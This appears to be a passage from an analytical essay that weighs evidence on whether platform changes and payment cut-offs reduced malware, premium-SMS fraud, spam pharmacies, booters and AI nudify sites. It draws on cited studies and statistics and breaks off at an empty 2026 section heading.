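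Smartphones gave fraudsters another device that could add charges to a phone bill. Premium-SMS trojans were apps, often posing as games or installers, that secretly texted premium-rate numbers. Lemos (2012) reported that they made up 79 percent of the mobile malware that the security company Lookout detected. In the first half of 2013, Russian versions alone still accounted for more than half of Lookout's detections, according to CRN's *Study*.

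Two changes made the fraud harder. Starting with version 4.2, Android asked users for permission before an app could text a number that might charge a premium. In November 2013, AT&T, Sprint and T-Mobile agreed to stop billing customers for commercial premium texts (Oregon Department of Justice, *Mobile Carriers Will Stop Billing Premium Text Messaging Charges*, 2013). The US Senate Commerce Committee found that these carriers and Verizon had insisted for years that their existing protections worked, then acted within weeks after Texas sued a company that handled such billing.

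In its Android security report for 2014, Google said that installations of SMS-fraud apps fell by about 60 percent between the first and last quarters. The report's table implies a larger drop of 72 percent, from 0.21 to 0.059 percent of apps installed from outside the official store. Google credited changes in carrier billing in several countries and the spread of Verify Apps, its scanner for harmful apps. It didn't directly credit the prompt that asked users to approve premium texts. Users refused about 12 percent of these requests, though they presumably wanted to send some of the texts they approved. The prompt also helped indirectly, because Google used the refusals to identify suspicious apps, which the scanner could then block for everyone.

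In 2014, the rate on phones set to US English fell by 60 percent, less than the worldwide rate did. This suggests that the American carriers' decision did not drive the worldwide decline. If it had, US phones should have improved more than others. But the US rate was already low at the start of the year, so most of the effect may have come earlier, and the language setting is a poor guide to location. The rate rose about 14-fold on Arabic-language phones and about tenfold on Brazilian ones, which may mean that some fraudsters changed countries.

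Others changed their billing method. Google noticed a rise in apps that automatically signed the phone up for subscriptions through websites, still charged to the phone bill. Google later restricted which apps could ask for access to text messages. The Kashmir Monitor's *These are the biggest threats to Android phones in India* reports that SMS fraud made up 0.003 percent of installations from Google's store in 2018. That figure isn't comparable with the 2014 ones, which cover apps from elsewhere. The fraud continues outside the official stores. In TechNadu's *When Your Phone is Subscribed Without Consent, the Attack Has Already Worked*, Kern Smith of the security company Zimperium describes apps that identify the victim's carrier, start a subscription suited to its billing system, and intercept the confirmation code before the victim sees it.

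### Why ransomware and password stealers survived

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, outlasted most of these changes, and so did malware that steals passwords. Locky, a common type of ransomware, and Dridex, which stole bank logins, used to arrive mainly through exploit kits. When the kits declined, criminals emailed the malware instead, often inside Word documents with macros. Ransomware also outlasted the macro block, and by 2026 criminals were delivering some of it through ClickFix.

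Takedowns didn't stop them for long either. According to Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?*, Dridex paused and then resurged after an attempt to shut it down in October 2015. At the end of May 2016, an outage hit Necurs, the botnet that sent most of the emails carrying Dridex and Locky. SecurityWeek reported that infections with both practically stopped on June 1, but that the operators were trying to recover within days. Because the outage was temporary, Necurs looked like a chokepoint only briefly.

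Exploit kit operators sometimes adapted. The operators of Magnitude, a kit used mainly in Asia, added a page that claimed Windows' built-in antivirus program couldn't update. The page led Internet Explorer users through steps to install what was actually Cerber ransomware. The attack needed no software flaw, so patching the browser didn't prevent it.

Ransomware and password stealers don't depend on any one way of getting in. A boot-sector virus had to use a boot sector, but ransomware can arrive through a browser flaw, an attachment, a stolen password or a persuasive phone call. Ransomware also brings in money, so a gang that loses its usual route has a reason to pay for another. In the terms of Thomas and colleagues, ransomware is a profit center and an exploit kit is a support center. They note that exploit kits are obsolete without access to flaws and web traffic.

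The contrast comes partly from how people name malware. They name exploit kits and macro malware after how they get in, and ransomware after what it does next. If a gang stops using an exploit kit and emails the same ransomware to the same people, the statistics show a steep fall in exploit kits even though the victims are no safer. Diallers and premium-SMS trojans were named after how they made money, and they declined when that became harder. Their decline is therefore better evidence that a kind of crime became less profitable, although fraudsters could still move to other kinds of phone billing.

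### Comparing the cases

The table adds AutoRun worms and macro malware to the other cases. The declines aren't comparable because some are measured in infections and others in attacks, campaigns or shares of incidents.

| Kind of malware | What changed | Measured fall | Evidence that the change caused it | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOS file viruses | Windows 3.0 and 3.1 | From about half of incidents in 1992 to roughly a tenth in 1995 | Strong: laboratory tests and a correct prediction | Boot-sector viruses |
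| Boot-sector viruses | Newer Windows versions, fewer floppies | From nearly 90% of incidents in 1995 to very few in 2000 | Fairly strong: a clear mechanism and a correct prediction | Macro and email viruses |
| Network worms | Firewall on by default, with patches, in 2004 | From 30,000 scanning computers a day to 5,000 | Fairly strong: timing and differences between versions, but several changes at once | Backdoors and bots that got in by other routes |
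| Exploit kits | Faster patching, safer browsers, less Flash | 67% fewer attacks in 2016 than in 2015 | Mixed: arrests and shutdowns came in the same year | Emailed malware, fake updates, support scams |
| Modem diallers | Broadband | No reliable figure | A clear mechanism, but no data | Premium-SMS trojans, years later |
| Premium-SMS trojans | Carrier billing, app scanning, permission prompt | 72% during 2014 | Moderate: several changes at once, and increases in some places | Subscription fraud through websites |
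| AutoRun worms | AutoRun turned off automatically in 2011 | 62–82% from January to May 2011 | Strong: timing, comparison with Windows 7, fewer blocked attempts | A shortcut flaw, to a limited extent |
| Macro malware | Macros from the internet blocked in 2022 | 66% fewer campaigns | Moderate: a clear mechanism, but no comparison group | Disk images, shortcuts, later ClickFix |
| Ransomware and password stealers | Loss of exploit kits, then of macros | No lasting fall shown | Not applicable | The same malware by other routes |

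The other cases mostly fit the contrast between AutoRun worms and macro malware. Boot-sector viruses and network worms spread on their own, and they faded once they lost the feature they needed. The people running exploit kits and premium-SMS fraud often switched to other methods.

Far fewer cases show a net reduction. The AutoRun change is the best example, because overall infection rates fell on the updated versions of Windows. Service Pack 2 is probably another, since computers that had it showed a lower rate of cleanups. Boot-sector viruses nearly disappeared, but total infections rose ninefold in the meantime. For exploit kits, nobody seems to have measured whether people who stopped encountering them lost less money to crime.

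AI-assisted fraud is more like ransomware than a boot-sector virus. The fraudster wants money, can reach the victim by email, text or phone, and can switch stories when one stops working. Closing one route should therefore move much of the fraud to the others, unless they are more expensive or the fraudster still has to go through the same step to get paid. AI-written malware that spreads on its own would be more vulnerable to a change in a platform's default settings.

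The table also has a selection problem. People easily remember kinds of malware that vanished, and can easily find a platform change that came shortly before. Changes that achieved nothing attract much less attention. If software makers and phone companies had tried 50 changes and only eight had worked, a list of those eight would look much like this table.

Some of the failures are on record. Microsoft's optional AutoRun update made no visible difference in 2009. Millions of people downloaded a tool for removing the Blaster worm in early 2004, but the number of infected computers still scanning the internet barely changed. The rush to buy antivirus software in 1992 suppressed viruses for only a few months. A fair estimate of how often platform changes work would require listing the changes before anyone knew the results, then following every one. White and colleagues came closest by publishing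 their predictions in advance, but they followed only a few changes, most of which were not intended to stop viruses.

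## Does cutting off payments stop online abuse?

Diallers and premium-SMS trojans declined when it became harder to add charges to a phone bill. Most people selling counterfeit goods online were paid by credit card instead. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of a large online pharmacy that received more than 95 percent of its revenue through card networks. A bank can close a seller's account without recognizing a malicious email or web page, so this defense should work equally well whether or not the seller uses AI.

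### The five parties to a card payment

Suppose someone uses a Visa card to buy fake Viagra from a website. The website (the merchant) sends the card number to its own bank, the acquiring bank. That bank uses Visa's card network to ask the customer's bank, the issuing bank, to approve the charge. If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside and sends it to the acquiring bank about a day later.

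The acquiring bank is the hardest of these for a dishonest seller to replace. Customers can dispute a charge for months afterwards, and if the merchant has disappeared, the acquiring bank has to refund them. Many banks therefore won't accept businesses they consider high-risk, such as online pharmacies and pornography sites. Those that do often hold back 10 percent of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days as protection. A high-risk merchant may also pay fees of 10 percent or more of each sale, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary shop.

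### Three banks behind most of the spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion web addresses, most of them from spam sent between August and October 2010, and picked out the sites selling drugs, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. They made more than 100 purchases and learned which acquiring bank had taken the money for 76 of them. These 76 purchases involved only 13 banks. Three of the banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study, measured by the volume of spam. This figure assumes that each business used the same bank for all its sites, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

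Other parts of the business were concentrated too. A single Russian company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised web domains. But spammers could buy domains in bulk for under $1 each and choose among about 900 registrars. Banks were much harder to replace. The researchers couldn't find even a middleman willing to provide a working card account in less than five days. Over another four months of purchases, many sellers changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

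A bank account therefore fits the definition of a chokepoint much better than a domain does. Consider a seller who takes $500,000 a month by card and whose bank holds back 10 percent for 180 days, or about six months. At any time the bank is holding

$500,000 × 0.10 × 6 = $300,000

The seller may lose all of this if the bank closes the account over a complaint. If a new account takes three weeks to open, the seller also misses about $350,000 in sales, though part of that would have paid for stock and commissions. At $5 per domain, a defender would have to take down 60,000 domains to cost the seller $300,000.

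A seller can limit the damage by using several banks. If it splits sales equally among four, losing one account puts $75,000 at risk, and orders can continue through the other three. The pharmacy business 33Drugs used four banks over one six-month period, but each additional account takes time and money to set up.

### What happened after a complaint

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for acquiring banks, and owners of well-known brands began using a faster complaint procedure. A drug company, for example, would buy a counterfeit of its own product from a website to find out which merchant account took the money. It would then send the evidence to the card network, which would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to act or face fines.

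McCoy and colleagues studied how cutting off payments affected 40 sales programs, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software, over about two years. Each program ran the shops, took the payments, and paid independent spammers a commission for bringing in customers. The researchers attempted 676 purchases with Visa cards, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

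The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a program after one of its merchant accounts stopped working.

| Dead accounts | Number | Next purchase used the same bank | Next purchase used a different bank | No further purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, no complaint | 185 | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| All, after a complaint | 48 | 10% | 69% | 21% |
| Drugs, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
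| Drugs, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints barely changed how often purchases began to fail, but they made programs much more likely to switch banks. Without a complaint, programs often opened another account at the same bank.

These figures understate the effect of complaints because they include only accounts that had stopped working. An account that nobody complained about might have kept working throughout the study and so been left out of the table. The table also counts a program as surviving if it found a new bank, even if it had to abandon the money its old bank was holding. McCoy and colleagues estimate that the abandoned money could exceed $1 million.

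The sample is too small to draw strong conclusions about software and drugs separately. If two of the six failed software programs had not failed, the failure rate would have been 25 percent instead of 38. The lower failure rate for drug programs after a complaint is probably due to chance too. Some programs had also become good at spotting test buyers, so a refused order didn't always mean the seller had lost its bank.

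### Why software sellers closed and pharmacies adapted

The software sellers' messages to each other are stronger evidence of a collapse. In late November 2011, a program called OEMPay told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that the sun was setting on the business, and wrote a week later that every such program had closed.

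McCoy and colleagues attribute this largely to persistence. One big software company complained about all the programs, then about each new account they opened. A seller whose accounts last 30 days and take three weeks to replace is unable to accept cards for about 40 percent of the time, and loses the held-back money whenever an account is closed. Banks also had little reason to take on a client who was certain to bring another complaint.

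A banking crisis in the Baltic states hit one of the software programs' four banks at about the same time as the complaints. The crisis, rather than the complaints, could explain why the programs lost that bank, but not why so many orders still failed after they had spread to eleven new ones.

The pharmacies made more money, and brand owners filed complaints against fewer of them. The pharmacies also found several ways to adapt, most of them costly. Fourteen programs began phoning customers to check their orders, and a few asked for a driver's license or a prescription. These checks kept out test buyers but also put off real customers. After one program demanded photo ID, a spammer working for it reported that only about 10 percent of his orders were going through.

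Other pharmacies misreported what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business, and at the start of the study close to 90 percent of the drug purchases had the correct code. By the last two months, about 70 percent had a wrong one, such as the code for grocery stores. Visa can impose large fines for miscoding, so these accounts were more likely to close suddenly. In March 2012, one spammer complained that Visa was hurting them badly.

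The complaint procedure also had a gap because only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it. Two programs that sold counterfeit software dropped the complaining company's products, kept their bank accounts and went on selling counterfeits of other companies' software, which displaced the abuse from one victim to others. Some pharmacies similarly replaced Viagra with sildenafil, its generic equivalent.

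*Priceless* shows that determined complainants can make it very hard for a business to accept cards, but not how far counterfeiting or spam fell overall. For example, someone who couldn't buy a cheap counterfeit program may have downloaded a free one.

### Fake antivirus and customers who complain

Pharmacy customers mostly got the pills they wanted, so brand owners had to look for violations themselves. Fake antivirus programs, by contrast, warned people about infections that didn't exist and charged to remove them, and many victims later asked their card companies for a refund.

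*The Underground Economy of Fake Antivirus Software* (Steigerwald, Vigna and colleagues, 2011) examines records from the servers of three fake antivirus businesses, which had earned over $130 million between them. The businesses tracked disputed charges and gave more refunds when disputes rose, so that they wouldn't lose their card accounts. The study suggests that payment companies could look for this pattern to identify such businesses. Some payment companies had little incentive to look. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Follow the Money*, a few dozen small processors handled these sales, and some knowingly encouraged the business for the revenue. Even those processors, however, would block an account with too many disputes.

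In June 2011, police raids disrupted card payments to sellers of fake antivirus software. By mid-August, new incidents had fallen by 60 percent, according to a security company quoted in eWeek's *Fake Antivirus Declines After June Raids Shut Down Credit Card Payments* (2011). That figure covers only the company's own customers over barely two months. The raids may also have put some sellers out of business directly, so the loss of card payments may not explain the whole decline.

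### PayPal and attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services known as booters sell these attacks by subscription to people who mostly couldn't launch one themselves. Many of the targets are home connections and game servers.

Booters are much smaller businesses than the pharmacies were. *Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2016) found that one of them, Asylum Stresser, earned about $35,000 in 18 months. A dedicated card account for a high-risk business cost $25,000 to $50,000 to set up, so booters relied on PayPal, where accounts were cheap and easy to open.

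The researchers monitored 23 booters for about six weeks, then began reporting their accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze them. Accounts lasted about eight days on average before the reporting began and about three days afterwards. The share of booters able to take PayPal on a given day fell from 70–80 percent to a low of about 10 percent, then varied between 10 and 30 percent. Seven of the 23 shut down. The monitoring ended less than two months after PayPal began acting, and Karami and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect would have lasted.

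A leaked database from vDOS, one of the most successful booters, covers a longer period. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) used it to show that vDOS had earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site that had earlier exposed the owners, reported the monthly figures. Revenue peaked at over $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted in the summer of 2015, and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month on record, in mid-2016. Attacks fell by about 40 percent, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000.

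The owners tried other ways to collect money. In August 2015, PayPal payments were $12,458 below their recent average and Bitcoin payments were $6,360 above theirs, which offset about half of the loss. The next month, the owners collected $18,167 through other card processors, but the processors kept closing the accounts, and by June 2016 this income was down to $1,700.

Pandey, Brunt and McCoy found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that vDOS customers who had paid by card or PayPal were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, so much of the extra Bitcoin income presumably came from new customers. Another booter, Lizard Stresser, accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2 percent of the people who registered ever paid, compared with 15 and 23 percent at two booters that took PayPal. Lizard Stresser had been in the news, so many of its users may only have been curious, but nearly a fifth of its support requests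 were about paying with PayPal.

An anonymous reader of the KrebsOnSecurity article argued that PayPal had been seizing so much of vDOS's income that $20,000 in Bitcoin was worth more to the owners than $40,000 had been before. That may be true, but vDOS still launched far fewer attacks. More seriously, nobody counted how many of its customers moved to another booter, though PayPal was acting against many booters at once, which would have limited such moves. The payment cut-off also didn't close vDOS, which kept running until police arrested its two alleged owners in September 2016.

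Profits explain much of the contrast between pharmacies and booters. A pharmacy taking in millions of dollars a month could afford several banks and a few fines, but a booter couldn't afford even one proper card account. Booters also sold to casual customers who would give up if paying became a nuisance, and many paid AI services for making sexual images have similar customers. But buying cryptocurrency has become much easier since 2015, so losing PayPal might drive away fewer customers today.

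### Ransomware and cryptocurrency

A company that can't open its files has a much better reason to learn to use cryptocurrency than a teenager who wants to knock a rival out of a video game. Ransomware gangs collect ransoms in cryptocurrency, without an acquiring bank. Unlike a bank transfer, which the bank can hold if it looks suspicious, a Bitcoin payment doesn't need anyone's approval. Governments can still go after the exchanges and laundering services that gangs later use to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

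Yet the share of victims who pay seems to have fallen steeply. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments: 78.9 percent in 2022, 62.8 percent in 2024 and 28 percent in 2025. Chainalysis credits better recovery from attacks, pressure from regulators not to pay, and police action that broke up large gangs, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. None of these blocks a payment, but good backups and questions from regulators make a company less willing to pay.

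Victims also have less reason to trust the gangs. Many gangs now steal data and demand money to delete it, sometimes without locking any files. When police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, reports that a record low share of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026. Only 15 percent paid when the attackers had stolen data without locking files. The rate rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80 percent of cases still ended without a payment, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

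Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports a similar fall in the share of victims who paid among another security company's clients, from 50 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21 percent (about six of 29 cases) a year later. Part of the overall fall may come from the shift to attacks that only steal data, since victims whose computers still work have less reason to pay.

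The gangs' income has held up better than the share of victims who pay, and was probably flat from 2024 to 2025. Chainalysis first counted $813 million in ransoms for 2024, then raised the figure to $892 million as it identified more payments. Its count for 2025 is about $820 million, which it expects to raise to about $900 million. Meanwhile, the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565. A gang can set a different price for each victim, so it can make up for fewer payments by demanding more from companies that can afford it.

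The number of attacks doesn't seem to have fallen either. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, and that the number of active gangs rose from 91 to 117 in three months. But gangs mostly list victims who haven't paid, so these lists grow when more victims refuse. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks and gangs list everyone who doesn't pay. If the share who pay falls from 62.8 to 28 percent, the number of listed victims rises from 372 to 720, even with no extra attacks. So the growth in listed victims overstates the growth in attacks by an unknown amount.

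### When lawful sellers lose their accounts

Merchant accounts are hard to replace for lawful businesses too. In July 2025, Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, removed a number of adult games and added a rule against content that breaks the standards of its payment processors or the card networks. About a week later, itch.io, a store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search and browsing pages.

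An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, had been pressing payment companies to act over games depicting rape and incest. Itch.io's response also affected lawful games with no such content. The store said it had to act quickly to protect its ability to take payments for everyone.

It was hard to tell who had made the decision. Mastercard said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases on its network. Valve responded that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand, and that Mastercard had declined to talk to Valve directly. With so many companies involved in each payment, a developer who wanted to appeal could easily be sent from one to the next.

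These companies also have an incentive to be too cautious. A bank that keeps a controversial merchant risks fines and bad publicity, and earns only a small fee on each sale. If it drops the merchant, nearly all the harm falls on the developers and their customers. A model provider has more reason to avoid refusing too many requests, because doing so annoys its own customers.

Wrongful payment cut-offs are also harder to escape than wrongful refusals by an AI model. Someone whose request is wrongly refused by one model can try another within a minute. Levchenko and colleagues point out that only Visa and Mastercard reach enough customers in Western countries, so a cut-off works against spammers, but a lawful store cut off by mistake can't simply switch to another card network.

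Supporters of payment cut-offs can reply that the counterfeit cases worked differently. The brand owner had to buy the product, show that it was counterfeit and identify the account that took the money. Nobody had to decide whether a whole category of goods was acceptable. If payment companies had acted only on evidence of a specific illegal sale, most of the games would have stayed up.

That rule would protect lawful sellers, but it would exclude some of the most effective measures. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain types of payment to the foreign banks that served spammers, as they already did for some online gambling. This would have been faster than pursuing one account at a time, but it would have cut off any honest pharmacy that used one of those banks. The researchers expected political resistance, thought the idea needed careful consideration,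 and noted that the spammers' goods might be legal in the countries where the banks were.

Advance notice of a cutoff and a right of appeal would help lawful sellers, but dishonest ones would use the extra time to open another account. One compromise is to let the merchant keep trading during an appeal while the bank holds back a larger share of its revenue. An honest store would get the money back if it won, while a counterfeiter would risk losing more money by continuing to trade.

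## Have chokepoints reduced AI-made intimate images of real people?

"Nudify" services use AI to turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or a sexual video, usually without that person's consent. Most of the victims are women and girls. Since 2025, service providers, payment companies, app stores, prosecutors and legislators have all acted against nudify services, making this the most direct test so far of outside pressure on a kind of AI misuse. The services have been much less cooperative than Itch.io, which hid its adult games as soon as it thought its card payments were at risk.

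### What a nudify service depends on

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, sort the technology behind these images into 11 kinds, grouped by what they contribute:

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Making the images | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps and sites that make models easy to use |
| Spreading them | Distribution channels, such as social media and dedicated websites |
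| Helping people find the tools and images | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
| Keeping the services running | Developer platforms, where people share models, and service providers such as web hosts |
| Collecting money | Payment processors |

Some of these can no longer be chokepoints. Nobody can recall a training dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. But a commercial nudify site depends on other companies to bring it customers, host it and process its payments.

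*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski et al., 2025) examined 20 nudification sites in July 2024 by going through each as a customer would, without uploading anyone's photo. Nineteen specialized in undressing women. On the cheapest paid plans, an image cost 31 cents on average. Eight sites ran affiliate programs, some of which paid promoters up to half the revenue from customers they referred. Five sold access to their model, which let others open nudification sites without building a model themselves.

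Half of the sites told users to get the consent of the person in the photo, but none checked. A photo doesn't show whether the person agreed, so a model can't check this from the image. Gibson and colleagues point out that a site could ask for proof, since some pornography sites already verify the identity of everyone who appears in an upload.

Many of the sites share suppliers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on online harms, surveyed 181 of them for *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Cloudflare delivered the pages of 58 percent, and the domain seller Namecheap had registered 36 percent. There is no sign that either company knew what these customers were doing. If Cloudflare dropped them all, more than half of the sites would have trouble at once, but ISD expects that operators could move quickly to another supplier unless several suppliers acted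 together. Many operators also run several sites, so they have a spare address when they lose one. These services come from few suppliers, as at a chokepoint, but replacing a supplier is quick and inexpensive.

### How the sites kept taking cards

In 2025, the attorneys general of 47 US states wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay, asking them to stop serving sellers of AI tools that make intimate images of real people. Many sellers already had another way to take payment. Of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied in 2024, 17 took cryptocurrency, eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards. Four offered discounts of 10 to 20 percent for paying in cryptocurrency.

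When PayPal cut off the attack-for-hire service vDOS in 2015, few of the service's card and PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. Some nudify sites can receive cryptocurrency even from customers who pay by card. ISD followed the payment process on 28 sites and found that some "pay by card" buttons led to a middleman that charges the card and passes cryptocurrency to the site. The customer sees a familiar checkout page and may not know that cryptocurrency was involved. The card company may see only a purchase from a cryptocurrency business.

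At least four of the 28 sites also accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy through Apple's or Google's app store and spend inside the messaging app Telegram. One site with more than a million monthly visitors recruited "dealers" to collect customers' money through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App. It advertised that dealers could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

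It is unclear whether the pressure has made card companies and PayPal less common on these sites. PayPal appeared on 40 percent of the sites in the 2024 study and on 11 percent of those in ISD's survey. But ISD's automated scan also found cryptocurrency on only 13 percent, compared with 85 percent in 2024. ISD says the scan missed some cryptocurrency, so it may have missed PayPal too. Payment pressure has probably raised the sites' costs, since the middlemen and dealers presumably take a share. Images cost around 30 cents each, so the sites could pass on much of the increase before many customers noticed.

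### Search engines, advertisements and app stores

The attorneys general also wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, asking them to steer users away from nudify tools and show warnings. ISD later searched for such tools on all three companies' search engines, and each returned links to them on the first page. ISD also asked six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, a similar question, and all six refused to list any. Anyone the chatbots refused could still find the tools quickly through a search engine.

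Search brings in more visitors than advertising, at least for the largest sites. The ten most popular sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. A quarter came from search results, while display ads and social media together brought about 6 percent. More than half of the visits were direct, for example from people who typed in the address. Some of those people may have first heard of the site from an ad, so 6 percent may understate advertising's share. Meta promised in June 2025 to act against nudify ads. ISD found that identical ads for one tool ran more than 600 times on Facebook and Instagram between April and July of that year, although some would have run before the promise.

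App stores have a better record. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photos. Both companies removed most of them. ISD still found nudify apps in both stores in March, but the same searches returned none in June. Apple and Google can do this because they control what appears in their stores, and an app maker can't easily reach as many phones without them. However, ISD searched for the words nudify apps use to advertise themselves, so it would have missed an ordinary photo editor or face-swapping app that does the same thing.

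### The closure of MrDeepfakes and the ban at Civitai

MrDeepfakes was the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, with more than 650,000 users. It opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned a forum on the same subject, and closed in May 2025. According to a notice on the site, a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service, and lost data made it impossible to continue. Neither the provider nor its reason is publicly known. The site closed a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

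Civitai, a website for sharing image models, came under pressure at about the same time. Its users also shared LoRAs, small add-on files that teach a model to reproduce something specific, such as one person's face. About 20 photos of a person are enough to make a LoRA of them. In spring 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. In May it also became unable to take card payments and turned to cryptocurrency.

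The news site 404 Media later found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, another site for sharing models. Researchers had earlier counted almost 35,000 deepfake models on the two sites, so the copies were perhaps a seventh of the total. The ban therefore probably made most of these files harder to find, though anyone who had downloaded one could still use it. LoRAs are also less necessary now that some newer tools can animate a single photo. This matters most for private individuals, since an abuser may have only one picture of them from a social media account.

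### What happened on three other forums

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) tested whether the closure of MrDeepfakes and the passage of the Act reduced activity elsewhere. They followed three forums for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was the "Adult Requests" board on 4chan, an anonymous and lightly moderated forum. They called the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86 percent asked for fake sexual images of real people, often the poster's girlfriend, coworker or classmate.

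Comparing activity before and after the two events would not be enough, because a forum can grow or shrink for unrelated reasons. The researchers needed an estimate of what would have happened without them. They used a method called synthetic control, which builds that estimate from similar things that the events shouldn't have affected. In this case, those were subforums on the same website for other kinds of pornography. The method gives each one a weight, w, and adds them up:

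expected posts = w₁ × posts in subforum 1 + w₂ × posts in subforum 2 + …

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The researchers choose them so that the mixture follows the deepfake subforum as closely as possible in the weeks before the events, then keep them fixed.

Suppose the deepfake subforum gets 1,000 posts a week. Two other subforums get 1,200 and 700, and 60 percent of the first plus 40 percent of the second is also 1,000. If those two later grow to 1,300 and 750, the same calculation gives an expected 1,080 posts for the deepfake subforum. If it actually gets 1,500, it has 420 more than expected.

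To check whether a gap that large could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other subforums, as if the events had affected that one instead. They then ranked the subforums by how much worse the prediction became after the events. The probability of the deepfake subforum ranking first of 27 by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

| Forum and measure | Average weekly gap from expected level | Rank | Probability by chance |
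|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts on the requests board | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, newly active contributors of "AI-generated" posts | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
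| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

Activity rose above the expected level on all three forums. The only decline was in celebrity posts on Website B, and it could easily be chance. The 4chan result is less certain than its size suggests. With only ten boards to compare, the lowest p-value the test could produce was 0.100, and researchers usually look for 0.05 or less. An incident had also taken 4chan offline for 11 days in April, and the site returned three days before the House vote.

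### Did the closure and the law cause the increase?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mostly moved activity from one site to another. Some former MrDeepfakes users probably moved, but they can't easily account for an increase this large. MrDeepfakes accumulated 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained 737 a week. Most of the extra posts came from somewhere else, unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier towards the end or its users posted much more after moving.

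Better AI tools could explain the increase. The method assumes that, without the closure and the law, deepfake subforums would have kept growing in line with other pornography. But if image and video models improved quickly during those months, the deepfake subforums would have grown faster anyway. The results from Website B fit this explanation, since posts tagged "AI-generated" rose while those tagged "Fakes" stayed close to the expected level. The researchers acknowledge that users may also have changed how they tagged their posts.

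Activity on Website A began to climb in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on March 16. When they reran the analysis from that date, the average gap was 763 posts a week, about the same as before. The increase was real, but the study can't establish which event caused it, or whether any of them did. Even if the increase had begun around the House vote, the study could not have separated the effects of the vote and the closure, because they were only a week apart.

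This is good evidence that losing the most notorious site did not reduce total activity on these forums, but weaker evidence that the pressure was useless, because activity might have grown even faster without it.

The study also tested the effect of an expected law more than the effect of enforcing it. President Trump signed the Act in May 2025, but platforms had another year to prepare for its main requirement, removing an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The data end in September 2025, eight months before that requirement took effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence of takedowns on any of the three forums. Website A has no procedure for requesting one. Website B seems to honor requests, and 4chan explains how to make them, but 4chan posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a complaint.

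### What the evidence from 2026 adds

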